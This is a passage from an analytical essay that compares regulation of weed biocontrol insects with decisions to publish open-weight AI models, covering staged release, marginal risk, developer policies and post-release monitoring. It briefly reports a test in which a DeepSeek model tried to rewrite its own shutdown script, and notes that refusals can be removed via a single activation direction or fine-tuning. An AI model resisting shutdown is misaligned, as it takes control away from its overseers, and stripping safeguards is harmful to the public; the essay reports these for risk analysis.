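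Where no regulator has to approve a release, private companies often make the decision. A developer can hold a model back under its own criteria, and a site such as Hugging Face can refuse to host it. But Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

### Proof, independence and neighbours

| | Weed agent in the United States | Open-weight model in December 2026 |
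|---|---|---|
| Is approval needed? | Yes, before release | Not in the EU or under US federal law; China can intervene |
| Who must make the case? | The applicant | In the EU, the developer must assess the risk but need not await a decision; in the US, mostly whoever objects |
| Who runs the tests? | Usually the applicant's team; agencies review the results | Usually the developer; outside testing varies |
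| Do neighbours have a say? | Canada and Mexico comment, without a veto | No general right to comment |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. In the United States, an applicant has to do more work or give up if nobody can tell whether an insect will damage a native plant, but a developer can publish a fine-tuned model even if nobody can tell whether it would help someone make a weapon. The rule for weed control agents is easier to defend when a release is irreversible, though it also keeps out some safe ones.

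Biological control is a weaker model of independent testing. CABI helped develop the garlic mustard weevil as an agent and also ran most of its safety tests. In its assessment, APHIS relied on the applicant's petition for information on the plant, the weevil and the tests. Hinz and colleagues noted in 2014 that TAG's members may be biocontrol practitioners. Researchers who have spent 20 years on an insect have a strong interest in seeing it released, even if they won't earn anything from sales.

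The independence comes mainly from the review. Reviewers from agencies with different priorities can read the results for each plant, notice an untested species and ask for another test. The public can then see much of the same evidence. AI developers could copy this fairly easily by giving reviewers complete results and enough time to demand new tests. METR's review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss partly did this, but its time limit ruled out lengthy new tests.

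Independent testing would still be better for models. A commercial developer has more money at stake than a university laboratory, and it can make a fine-tuning test look reassuring by training too little. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of systemic-risk models to bring in qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find any. A government institute could run its own fine-tuning attack before release, so the developer wouldn't control how hard the testers tried.

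The weevil also shows that a neighbouring country may have little say in a release. Canada approved it in June 2018, and practitioners released it in Ontario while American officials were still assessing it. APHIS's assessment treats a release at one site as a release everywhere with suitable hosts and climate, and its climate map shows a good match around the Great Lakes. By that reasoning, Canada had in effect already decided for part of the United States. The effect is wider with model weights, because the first country to allow publication decides for almost everyone.

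### Would licensing entrench large firms?

A common objection to licensing open models is that it would protect the companies that already dominate the market. An assessment would cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If it cost $2 million, it would add 1% to a $200 million training budget but 40% to a $5 million one. Large firms also have more lawyers and easier access to officials, so they may shape the rules to suit themselves. Tse and colleagues list lower barriers to entry as a benefit of open weights, and licensing could reduce that benefit for both developers and every business that builds on their models.

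Supporters of licensing can reply that a rule limited to the most capable models would leave most small developers alone. That helps, but a computing threshold will become a worse guide to capability as developers learn to train strong models with less computing power. Public funding would address the cost of testing more directly. Minnesota's trust fund helped pay for tests on an insect that no company would have profited from, and a government could likewise pay to test a small developer's model.

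Delay may be a bigger problem than fees. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly two to seven months, so a six-month queue could double the gap or more. The developer would lose most of the value of its release while closed competitors kept selling their models. A licence that applied only to open weights would make this worse, even if applying were free.

A fixed waiting period would meet much of the objection. A developer whose model exceeded a high capability threshold could submit its test results and publish after, say, 30 days unless the regulator gave written reasons for stopping it. Officials could act before the weights were out, and a small company would know how long it had to wait. The regulator would need enough skilled staff to read the results in time. Otherwise, its silence would no more indicate approval than the silence of a TAG member who missed the deadline.

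## Weighing benefits, harms and delay

When a regulator refuses a safe agent, the weed keeps spreading and nobody finds out that the refusal was a mistake. In *Successes We May Not Have Had* (2014), Hinz and colleagues worked around this by examining five past cases in which agents had controlled a weed in the United States, at least locally, without serious known harm. They concluded that regulators would probably refuse all of these agents today.

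### Five successes that regulators might now refuse

| Weed and agent | Reason to refuse it today | Known harm by 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| St John's wort: a leaf beetle | Develops on native relatives and a garden plant | Attacked both, but the native plant stayed common and nurseries still sell the garden plant |
| Field bindweed: a gall mite | Could live on all nine related *Calystegia* species tested, two of them federally protected | None reported, but nearly all the native species at risk grow only in California, which refused the mite |
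| Purple loosestrife: two leaf beetles | Eat crepe myrtle, a popular ornamental | Short-lived feeding near large beetle outbreaks |
| Dalmatian toadflax: a stem weevil | Develops on native plants, including one that Ohio lists as endangered | None reported, but the weevil had only just reached California, where another native host grows |
| Tropical soda apple: a leaf beetle | A few larvae matured on eggplant | None reported |

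Refusing to release biocontrol beetles would have meant losing large benefits. St John's wort had infested more than 800,000 hectares in California, and the beetle released against it reduced the infested area to less than 1% of that. Researchers have estimated that the soda apple beetle could save Florida $3 million to $8 million a year.

The test results either matched what happened later or overstated the danger. Soda apple beetles laid an average of 68 eggs on the weed and 0.2 on eggplant. Some larvae had matured on eggplant, so researchers searched 30 unsprayed eggplant fields in South America and found no beetles. They then ran an open-field test, in which the beetles left the crop alone. They predicted that the beetles were very unlikely to attack eggplant in Florida, and nobody has reported an attack. Researchers also predicted that newly emerged purple loosestrife beetles would feed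 a little on two native relatives of the weed, and the beetles did. They also fed briefly on two unrelated plants, which nobody had predicted.

We can't judge from the retrospective whether American rules are too strict overall, because Hinz and colleagues chose cases that had turned out well. They left out *Rhinocyllus*, the weevil that attacks native thistles, because it is not safe, but a rule that stopped the agents they chose would also have stopped it. To judge the rule, we would need to count both the good and the bad agents it blocks. Two of the five cases are also unfinished, since the mite and the toadflax weevil have had little contact with the plants most at risk.

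The claim that regulators would refuse these agents is a judgement. Hinz and colleagues based it largely on APHIS's refusal of a weevil that could develop on safflower in the laboratory but ignored it in five open-field experiments. They also noted that reviewers had not recommended a second soda apple beetle, even though it laid almost no eggs on eggplant and its larvae could not develop on the plant. But the garlic mustard weevil passed APHIS's environmental assessment despite isolated bad laboratory results, so one such result does not always lead to refusal.

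Counting only harm, or looking only at the first year, can also mislead regulators about the plant they want to protect. A flea beetle released against leafy spurge also attacked a native spurge growing among the weeds. In 1999, 87% of the native plants had feeding damage, and 36% of the heavily damaged ones died. By 2002, the weed's cover had fallen from over 50% to under 6%, and the native population had grown from 31 plants to 542, with damage on fewer than 3% of them.

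Hinz and colleagues complain that APHIS has no mandate to weigh benefits like this against the risks. They want American regulators to assess the whole habitat, including what happens to it if nobody releases anything, and point to New Zealand's system as the closest existing example.

### Releases that achieve little

A benefit has to be likely as well as large, and many agents achieve nothing. In *Biological control of weeds*, a 2018 analysis of the world catalogue, Schwarzländer and colleagues found that about 63% of releases led to establishment and that about two-thirds of the targeted weeds came under some degree of control. The degree of control varies widely, and several agents often contribute to controlling one weed, so the chance that any single release will control its target is much lower than two-thirds.

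An agent that dies out does no lasting harm. The worst outcome is an agent that establishes but barely affects the weed, because the country then carries a permanent risk for almost no benefit. A regulator should therefore want evidence that an agent damages the weed before accepting even a small risk to native plants.

Benefits and harms are harder to weigh for open-weight models than for biocontrol organisms, because some of the worst harms do not depend on how many people use the model. A model with few users brings few benefits, but it may still be dangerous, because a single capable attacker needs only one copy.

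### The value of waiting

A developer that expects a release to do more good than harm might still do better to wait if it will know more in six months and cannot take the release back. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), about decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. They showed that the possibility of learning more counts against an irreversible step, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

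A simple version has two periods. Let *b* be the net benefit of having the model available in the first period, and let *V* be the net value of everything that follows, which is uncertain at the start and known by the second period. Writing E for the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities,

value of releasing now = *b* + E(*V*)

value of waiting = E(max(*V*, 0)).

The "max" is there because a developer that has waited can decline to release if *V* turns out to be negative. Subtracting one line from the other shows that waiting is better when

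E(max(−*V*, 0)) > *b*,

that is, when the expected loss avoided is greater than the benefit given up in the meantime.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring a net benefit of 10 in its first six months. There is an 80% chance that it is safe and will bring a further benefit of 60 afterwards, and a 20% chance that people will find a dangerous use for it, causing harm of 100.

| Choice | If safe (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
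|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 38 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| Release now and recall if dangerous | 70 | 10 | 58 |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so a developer that asked only whether the benefits exceed the risks would release. Waiting has an expected value 10 higher. The option in the last row is the best of the three, but it is impossible for published weights. A company that only hosts its model can do something close to it, so it can reasonably launch a model that an open-weight developer should hold back for a while, even if both have the same test results.

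### When delay loses

Releasing now is better than waiting if the benefit lost to delay is large enough. If the first six months were worth 25 instead of 10, releasing now would be worth 53 and waiting would still be worth 48. This could be the case with a model that defenders urgently need, or with an insect that attacks a fast-spreading weed.

Waiting is also worse than releasing at once if the developer learns too little from it. If six months of testing revealed only 40% of dangerous models and the developer released the rest, the value of waiting would fall to 48 − 0.6 × 20 = 36, just below the 38 from immediate release. With these numbers, testing has to catch more than half of the dangerous models to justify the delay. Even a test that caught every dangerous model would not justify it if the test also rejected more than about a fifth of the safe ones. The five American agents suggest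 that a strict test can easily reject that many.

Some information becomes available only after release, although the formula assumes that all of it arrives either way. Nobody learned how much the weevil would damage the Nebraska thistles until it reached them, and six more months in quarantine would not have shown this. A developer can use a delay to run more fine-tuning tests, but it will learn little about what millions of unsupervised users would do.

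Arrow and Fisher's argument also depends on only one of the choices being reversible. In weed control, both choices may be partly irreversible. Hinz and colleagues point out that an invasive plant often changes a habitat permanently, so refusing a release can also cause lasting losses. For a model, waiting usually means losing only some months of use and perhaps a lead over competitors.

However, if another company publishes an equally dangerous model during the six months, the danger exists anyway, and the first developer has lost the benefits of an earlier release for no gain in safety. Developers often use this argument to justify a release, and it leads to the idea of marginal risk.

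### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess it. An assessor names a specific threat, estimates how serious it already is without open models, and considers existing defences. The assessor then examines the evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for many of the threats people worried about.

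Comparing a model with what is already available is sensible, within limits. If a model gives instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, withholding it protects nobody. Without a comparison, almost any capable tool looks dangerous. Tse and colleagues adopt this approach but say that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing ones.

The weakness of judging a model against those already available is that every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose developers may publish any model that is at most 5% more dangerous than the best one already available. Fourteen releases in a row could each add the full 5% and still pass, and the last would be about twice as dangerous as the model they started from (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98).

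The same reasoning lets two companies each justify a release. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that its model adds little danger because the other will publish a similar one next month. If both held back, the danger would be avoided, but neither company's marginal comparison will show this because each assumes the other will release.

Equal increases in a threat also do not always cause equal harm. Platte thistle could withstand the seed loss from native insects, but not the additional loss from the weevil. Similarly, if defenders can barely patch their software in time, a modest increase in attacks may do far more damage than an earlier increase of the same size.

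A fixed baseline would deal with much of this. Developers could keep comparing each model with the latest ones, but also compare it with those available on a fixed date, such as January 2026, and report both results. The second comparison would show how much risk a series of small increases had added, though not how much total risk is acceptable.

The choice of baseline also matters because comparing an open-weight model with a closed one ignores the supervision that surrounds the closed model. An open-weight model that matches a closed model's capability can therefore still add a lot of risk. The fairest comparison is with what an attacker can already get without supervision, which usually means other open-weight models after similar fine-tuning. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models when it tested gpt-oss, so its tests fell short of this comparison.

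### What open weights add

Developers who count only the harm that a release adds should also count only the benefit it adds. A model slightly better than those already available adds little of either. Many of the benefits that people credit to open weights come from having access to a capable model, which a hosted service could also provide.

Among the benefits of open weights, the evidence is strongest for research. Thinking Machines credits work on open weights with showing how shallow refusal training is. Researchers found they could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity, and that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. The tampering experiments by Che and colleagues also needed open weights, but they used a small model far from the frontier. Such work is a good reason to have some open-weight models, but a weaker reason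 to publish the most capable one. Some problems may appear only in the strongest models, though vetted researchers could study many of these without the weights being made public.

The evidence that open weights help defenders is mixed. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in a US government contest on automated software repair had fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws. Hugging Face also used a Chinese open-weight model after its break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports the company's count of more than 2,400 vulnerabilities found by its model in 269 software projects. This is the most impressive figure, but it is less relevant because Z.ai announced it before publishing the weights. It is evidence that a capable model helps defenders, not that they need to download it.

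Attackers benefit as well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says researchers found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on how quickly people install fixes, which varies greatly between a large software company and a small hospital.

Open-weight models can protect privacy because an organisation that runs a model on its own machines need not send its records to anyone. Few organisations can get this benefit directly from the largest models. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calls the hardware hurdle for that model brutal and puts the minimum at 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. Smaller open-weight models offer the same privacy for less money and usually at lower risk.

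Finally, Tse and colleagues argue that open weights spread control over AI beyond a few companies and countries, and let people adapt models to languages and professions that large developers neglect. This may be the most important benefit in the long run, and it is the hardest to measure. The page hosting Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) shows about 410,000 downloads in a month but only three fine-tuned versions, along with 37 that others have compressed to run on cheaper hardware. People can keep their own versions private, so the true number is higher. Still, for the very largest models, many more people seem to want to run the weights than to adapt them.

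### How developers decide

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only other parties, such as the sites that host copies, can respond.

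To place a model in a zone, developers consider where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want one overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor. That is realistic, because the same hacking ability is less dangerous where people patch their software quickly. But two honest assessors could then put the same model in different zones, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was wrong.

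#### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.AI, which helped write the framework, faced such a decision in August 2026. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training. According to the model card, its hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected. It completed 130 of 869 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so the company was presumably surprised by how much the skill improved.

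On 14 August, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time, selected security partners could test the model in controlled settings, and subscribers to its coding service could use the hosted version. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. Tse and colleagues describe this as a staged release and say the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. That account comes partly from the company itself, and the model card includes capability scores but no results from those evaluations.

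Two weeks is enough for partners to find and fix some flaws before everyone has the model, but it is short for a serious fine-tuning test. Z.AI also said at the outset how long the delay would be. In the two-period example, waiting is valuable only because the developer may decide not to release, so a delay with a planned end date is worth much less unless the company is prepared to extend it. Z.AI may have been prepared to, but it did not publish which results would have led it to extend the delay.

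DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nonetheless warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Because OpenAI sells competing closed models, his warning should be treated with some caution but not ignored.

#### Stages without a timetable

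Thinking Machines proposes a longer sequence. A limited group first uses the model through the developer's servers, then the public does so under monitoring. Next, the company would let people fine-tune the model on its servers, and the weights may follow. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. The stage is still a good idea, because it gives users much of the freedom they want from open weights while the developer can watch for abuse and cut off access.

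At each step, Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The sequence need not end in publication. A model that is too risky today may become acceptable once defences have improved. The company says it has not settled what evidence should justify the next stage or what should stop the process, and that it plans to publish a more detailed framework.

#### DeepSeek's three levels

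DeepSeek published the most specific criteria on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its risk policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will now decide separately whether to approve a model for hosted use and for release as downloadable weights. It will assess four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, it will compare the new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models that others offer only through controlled services.

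| Level in a risk area | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, consideration of staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | No publication unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines |

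Grading each area separately is clearly better than using an overall score, since a model can be mediocre in general but excellent at one dangerous thing. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report. At L2, it prioritizes safeguards that still work after release (程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, another Chinese report). Staff must also record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to risk, which partly answers the objection to small steps.

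Separate approval matters because the hosted and downloadable versions of a model can behave differently. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. ChinaTechNews reports a rate of 40% without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those safeguards. This was a test, not an incident in the field, but it also gives Tse and colleagues a reason to reconsider leaving loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks.

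DeepSeek will test candidates for open release without the filters on its servers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This test is necessary but less demanding than an adversarial fine-tuning test, which also removes the model's trained refusals.

GLM-5.3 shows how hard the levels could be to apply. In Z.AI's own comparison, it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, above the closed models Claude Fable 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). That would put it at L3. On the test of building working attacks, it succeeded 130 times, well above the other open-weight models listed but far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 293, which suggests L2. The first result is also uncertain because it came from one run of 1,507 tasks, and the standard error of about one percentage point is larger than GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5.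 A developer that wanted the lower level could choose the test that gave it, so developers should name the tests before they have the scores.

Both baselines also move for reasons unrelated to safety. If a careless competitor publishes a stronger model, an unchanged DeepSeek model could move from L2 in November to L1 in December. The upper baseline might move more slowly for a time. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to work on safeguards. If closed developers slow down and open ones don't, more open-weight models will reach L3.

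At that point the decision depends on the safety margin, which outsiders may not be able to see. DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis for its strongest models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management and product as well as safety. The company does require model evaluators to be organisationally independent of those who release the models. That helps, but DeepSeek still has to convince a committee of its own staff rather than a separate agency, as a biocontrol applicant must. It could reduce this difference by letting an outside evaluator see the margin and report whether the evidence supports it.

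### Field trials and staged release

Staged release resembles how an insect moves from quarantine to open-field tests and then to a first release site. California, for example, at first refused the purple loosestrife beetles because they had eaten crepe myrtle in quarantine. Researchers in Oregon, where the beetles were already established, then placed crepe myrtles at increasing distances from a heavily attacked stand of loosestrife. Severe damage stopped within about 30 metres of the stand, and almost all damage within 50. After these results, California allowed releases in the north of the state.

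California could wait because other states had gone first, and the experiment was possible only because their releases could not be undone. Some state still had to make the first irreversible release. Open-weight developers can also learn from earlier releases, for example by studying what people did with GLM-5.2 before deciding whether to release GLM-5.3. But no state or country can keep a model out while it watches the effects elsewhere, because a model published anywhere is available almost everywhere within hours.

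Even in biology, restricting a release works only for a while. In 2008 California allowed a release of 1,400 toadflax weevils about 640 km from the nearest known population of a native plant that they might attack. Those weevils stayed near the release site, as intended, but within three years others had turned up in northern California, probably from Oregon.

Testing insects in an open field in their native range adds no new risk, because they already live there. The nearest equivalent for a model is hosted fine-tuning, in which outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The developer can end that trial by closing the accounts, provided that nobody steals the weights. A first release of insects at a single site is less safe, but there is still some chance to reverse it until the insects establish a population. But once one person outside the developer's control has kept a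 copy of published weights, the developer can no longer withdraw them, so no trial of publication can be fully reversible, however small the first group of downloaders is.

Hosted trials leave out the most important condition, unmonitored use. People who know that a company logs their requests will probably keep their most harmful ones for a model they can run at home. Finding a lot of abuse in a hosted trial is a strong reason not to release the weights, but finding little is much weaker evidence for releasing them, like a choice test in which the organism leaves non-target species alone.

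## Monitoring after release and the remedies that remain

Some effects of a release appear only after the organism or model has left its developer's control, so someone has to monitor for them. For a biocontrol insect, this means measuring plant populations as well as leaf damage, because a plant can lose many of its leaves without its population shrinking.

### Telling damage from decline

Quarantine testers know which native plants the insect accepted in a cage, so before the release they can name the species to monitor and find wild populations of them. Hinz and colleagues say that systematic surveys of this kind are still rare. They want monitoring to run for several years, ideally including a year when the insect is extremely abundant around the native plant, because spillover is most likely then. They also suggest combining field records with a model of the plant's population, or running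 an experiment.

Blossey, Dávalos and colleagues (2018), in *A proposal to use plant demographic data*, want regulators to judge biocontrol agents by their effects on plant populations. They note that people rarely collect plant population data for any method of weed management, including herbicides.

Researchers did collect it for *Mogulones crucifer*, a root-feeding European weevil that Canada first released in 1997 against houndstongue, a rangeland weed. The weevil sometimes also feeds and breeds on native relatives of houndstongue, including the wildflower *Hackelia micrantha*. In *Nontarget herbivory by a weed biocontrol insect is limited to spillover*, Catton, Lalonde and De Clerck-Floate (2015) tested how serious this was by creating small outbreaks. They released groups of 300 weevils into wild patches of *H. micrantha* in Alberta, some of which also contained houndstongue.

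The weevil apparently could not live on the native plant alone, because after two years the researchers found none in the patches without houndstongue. That makes the attack on the native plant spillover from houndstongue. The team also checked plants with feeding scars for eggs, and found them on 90% of the scarred houndstongue plants but only 30% of the scarred native plants. A surveyor who assumed that every scarred plant had eggs would have overstated breeding on the native plant about threefold.

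A companion paper, *Biocontrol insect impacts population growth of its target plant species* (2016), examined whether the damage reduced either plant's numbers. The researchers followed individual plants over two yearly intervals, at sites with released weevils and at control sites without them. The control sites matter because a dry summer can kill plants whether or not weevils are present. The researchers used these records to build matrix models, which divide a population into life stages and list the chance that a plant in each stage survives, moves to another stage or produces offspring. The matrix gives λ, the population's yearly growth rate.

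To trace a difference in λ to its causes, the team compared the two kinds of site rate by rate:

difference in λ ≈ sum of (difference in each rate × sensitivity of λ to that rate).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insect cuts a plant's seedling survival by 0.20 and its adult survival by 0.05. If the population growth rate, λ, has a sensitivity of 0.05 to seedling survival and 0.6 to adult survival, the seedling losses lower λ by 0.01 and the adult losses by 0.03. The adult losses would harm the population more, even though the seedling losses would be much easier to notice.

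In the year after release, the weevil killed enough young houndstongue plants to push the weed's λ below 1, so its population was projected to shrink. The native plant's λ never fell below 1, and the analysis found no significant contribution from any of its rates to the differences between release and control sites.

This is good evidence, but it covers only two yearly intervals, which is few for a plant that does better or worse depending on the weather. A small effect also might not reach significance in an experiment of this size. Catton and colleagues argue that their conclusions probably apply widely, because *M. crucifer* is among the least specialised of modern weed agents and the native plant is probably one of its favourites. Their argument is persuasive for other cases of spillover, but it hardly applies to insects such as the thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus*, which can live on native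 plants where the weed is absent.

### What New Zealand found by looking

New Zealand probably has the most thorough post-release surveys in the world. Of the 50 weed agents it had released by 2008, eight (16%) have attacked non-target plants. The 24% mentioned earlier is based on only the 33 agents that researchers had systematically surveyed.

The lower figure is correct only if the 17 unsurveyed agents are harmless. If they attacked other plants at the same rate as the rest, there would be about four more undiscovered cases. There may be fewer, since an agent that never established could not have attacked anything. The higher figure is also uncertain, because it is based on only 33 agents. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 41%, so New Zealand's true rate could be close to the 13% recorded worldwide.

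More searching raised the number of known attacks but found only minor damage, as one would expect if people tend to notice the worst cases anyway. Hinz and colleagues believe that specialists would have seen and reported major harm, at least in the countries most active in weed control. That seems likely for a conspicuous plant near a road, but less so for a rare one on a remote hillside. Nobody can correct the worldwide rate the way New Zealand corrected its own, because other regions have not published how many agents they have surveyed.

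A list of species drawn up before release can still miss a problem. In 1993, New Zealand released a sap-sucking insect to control Scotch broom, and the insect turned out to carry a previously unknown bacterium. Landcare Research reports concern that the insect could pass the bacterium to other plants. Monitors therefore need some time and money for problems nobody predicted.

### Who pays for looking

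New Zealand's surveys are part of a long-running public research effort, and the government funds Landcare Research's weed programme. In many places, most of the money goes into finding and screening new agents. Established insects generate no revenue to pay for ten years of fieldwork. Hinz and colleagues suggest that shortages of money, equipment and training may partly explain why Africa and Oceania report few attacks.

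Teams also have an incentive not to look hard for damage, because finding it may make their next application more difficult. Hinz and colleagues want every project to include monitoring and to give it as much weight as testing before release. A regulator could bring this about by withholding a permit until the applicant has secured the money for monitoring.

### What people can do about an established insect

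The easiest response to harm is to stop moving the insect to new places. American officials did this with *Rhinocyllus* in 2000 and with the tamarisk beetles in 2010. Such a ban can protect areas that the insect would not soon reach by itself, though the tamarisk beetles kept spreading.

Land managers can also protect particular sites. Catton and colleagues recommend removing the target weed around valued native populations. This should work against spillover, because the insects come from the weed and disappear without it. It could fail or even backfire against sustained attack, since the native plant would be the only food left. Managers would then have to net or spray individual plants every year, which is feasible for a few dozen rare thistles but not for a prairie.

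Eradication has worked on a small scale. The cactus moth *Cactoblastis*, which had reached Florida from the Caribbean, turned up on Mexico's Isla Mujeres in 2006 and on nearby Isla Contoy in 2007. Mexican officials destroyed infested cacti and eggs, trapped moths and released sterilised ones to disrupt breeding. Mexico declared both outbreaks eradicated in 2009.

The campaign had advantages that most would lack. The islands were small, officials found the moth early, and Mexico had a prickly pear crop to protect. But the campaign did not address the source of the invasion. The moth remained in the Caribbean and Florida and later spread along the Gulf Coast as far as Texas, so Mexico has to keep watching for new arrivals.

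### Signs a released model leaves

Developers of open-weight models have no equivalent of a field site where they can observe what happens after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts that misuse of these models is difficult to monitor after release, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. These priorities are sensible, but they leave nobody checking whether the safeguards worked.

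American guidance has a similar gap. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It covers AI systems and the components that interact with them directly, but not how models spread through society. It lists the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier to monitoring large-scale impacts. Most of the practices it discusses depend on somebody operating the system and being able to read its logs. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can monitor its own copy this way, but the model's developer can't.

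The remaining evidence about how people use a released model is indirect. Download counts show roughly how much interest a model attracts, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Surveys of derivatives on public hosting sites can show how many people openly advertise versions without safeguards, though they miss privately kept versions, which probably include the most dangerous ones.

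Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring comparable closed models for abuse, because their hosts can see the requests. If criminals start asking a hosted model to write a new kind of scam message, others are probably asking downloaded models for them too. This can reveal the type of misuse but is a poor guide to how much there is, since people with something to hide have good reason to prefer a private copy. Companies that serve the open model itself to paying customers could provide more direct evidence if they agreed to share summaries of the abuse they see.

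Incident reports cover actual harm, though unevenly. Participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations have little incentive to file them, and the existing databases use different criteria. Rao and colleagues add that reports about individuals may not capture harm spread thinly across thousands of people. A model that made a million fraudulent emails slightly more convincing might never appear in a database, even if it cost people more money than a conspicuous break-in.

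These signals also lack an equivalent of Catton's control sites. An ecologist can compare patches with and without weevils, but a published model reaches almost everywhere at once. If online fraud rises the following month, the cause may be the new model, an older one, or something unrelated to AI. Analysts can get some evidence by comparing the trend before and after the release, but several models often appear within weeks of each other, which makes it hard to attribute a change to any one of them.

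### Tracing a model's ancestry

Attribution would be easier if investigators could tell which model they were looking at. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, hidden signals that a developer adds on purpose, as one of the main ways to do this. Some watermarks are added by software as the model generates text, and anyone running the model can switch that software off. Others are built into the weights, as a distinctive behaviour or a faint pattern in the numbers, and are harder to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning, merging or compression can still make current watermarks undetectable.

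The other method needs no preparation by the developer. A fine-tuned model's weights usually still resemble those of the model it came from, so a statistical test can estimate whether two models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues report that comparing one pair of models takes little computation, but that current methods can't trace how all the models on a platform are related. The tests also work poorly on models merged from several parents and on models whose origin someone has deliberately disguised.

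Ancestry tests are more useful for investigating a particular suspicious model than for screening every public model. Hugging Face, the largest hosting site, had about 2.14 million public model repositories in October 2025. Comparing each of them with 50 well-known base models would take about 107 million tests. If one test in 1,000 gave a false match, investigators would get roughly 100,000 false leads.

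Developers don't seem to rely on either method. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models, although developers could use these techniques without reporting them.

The simplest way to trace models is to read what their uploaders write about them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this method in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They extracted about a million links between models and their derivatives from the October 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face. They identified 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware, and looked for public evidence of those restrictions in 133,812 descendants.

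In the fitted curve, the share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps of derivation. After one step, only 38% of descendants had enough public information for an outsider to judge which rules applied. That share rose above half at some of the next three steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven.

Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon" because by then at least 80% of descendants have missing or ambiguous evidence. The name makes the situation sound better than it is, since most descendants already lack clear evidence at the first step.

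They also simulated what a hosting site could do about missing licences. If the site copied a parent's terms to its derivatives, the horizon stayed at seven steps until the rule covered more than half of the affected models, because many model families have no stated terms anywhere upstream to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare terms worked better, raising the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% coverage and 19.8 at 75%. Part of that gain comes from the simulation labelling models with nothing to inherit as restricted, an assumption that settles their status without establishing what their developers wanted.

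Decay on this scale may not be inevitable. Xu and colleagues followed restrictive licences through Python packages, which list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Restrictiveness fell over the first two steps and then roughly levelled off. The comparison is loose, because they used a different measure and chose licences that legally require many derived works to keep the same terms.

The study is about public evidence, and a restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a web page. A perfectly preserved licence would help an honest company find out what it may do with a model and give a hosting site clearer grounds for removing one, but it would not stop a criminal.

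### What people can do about a published model

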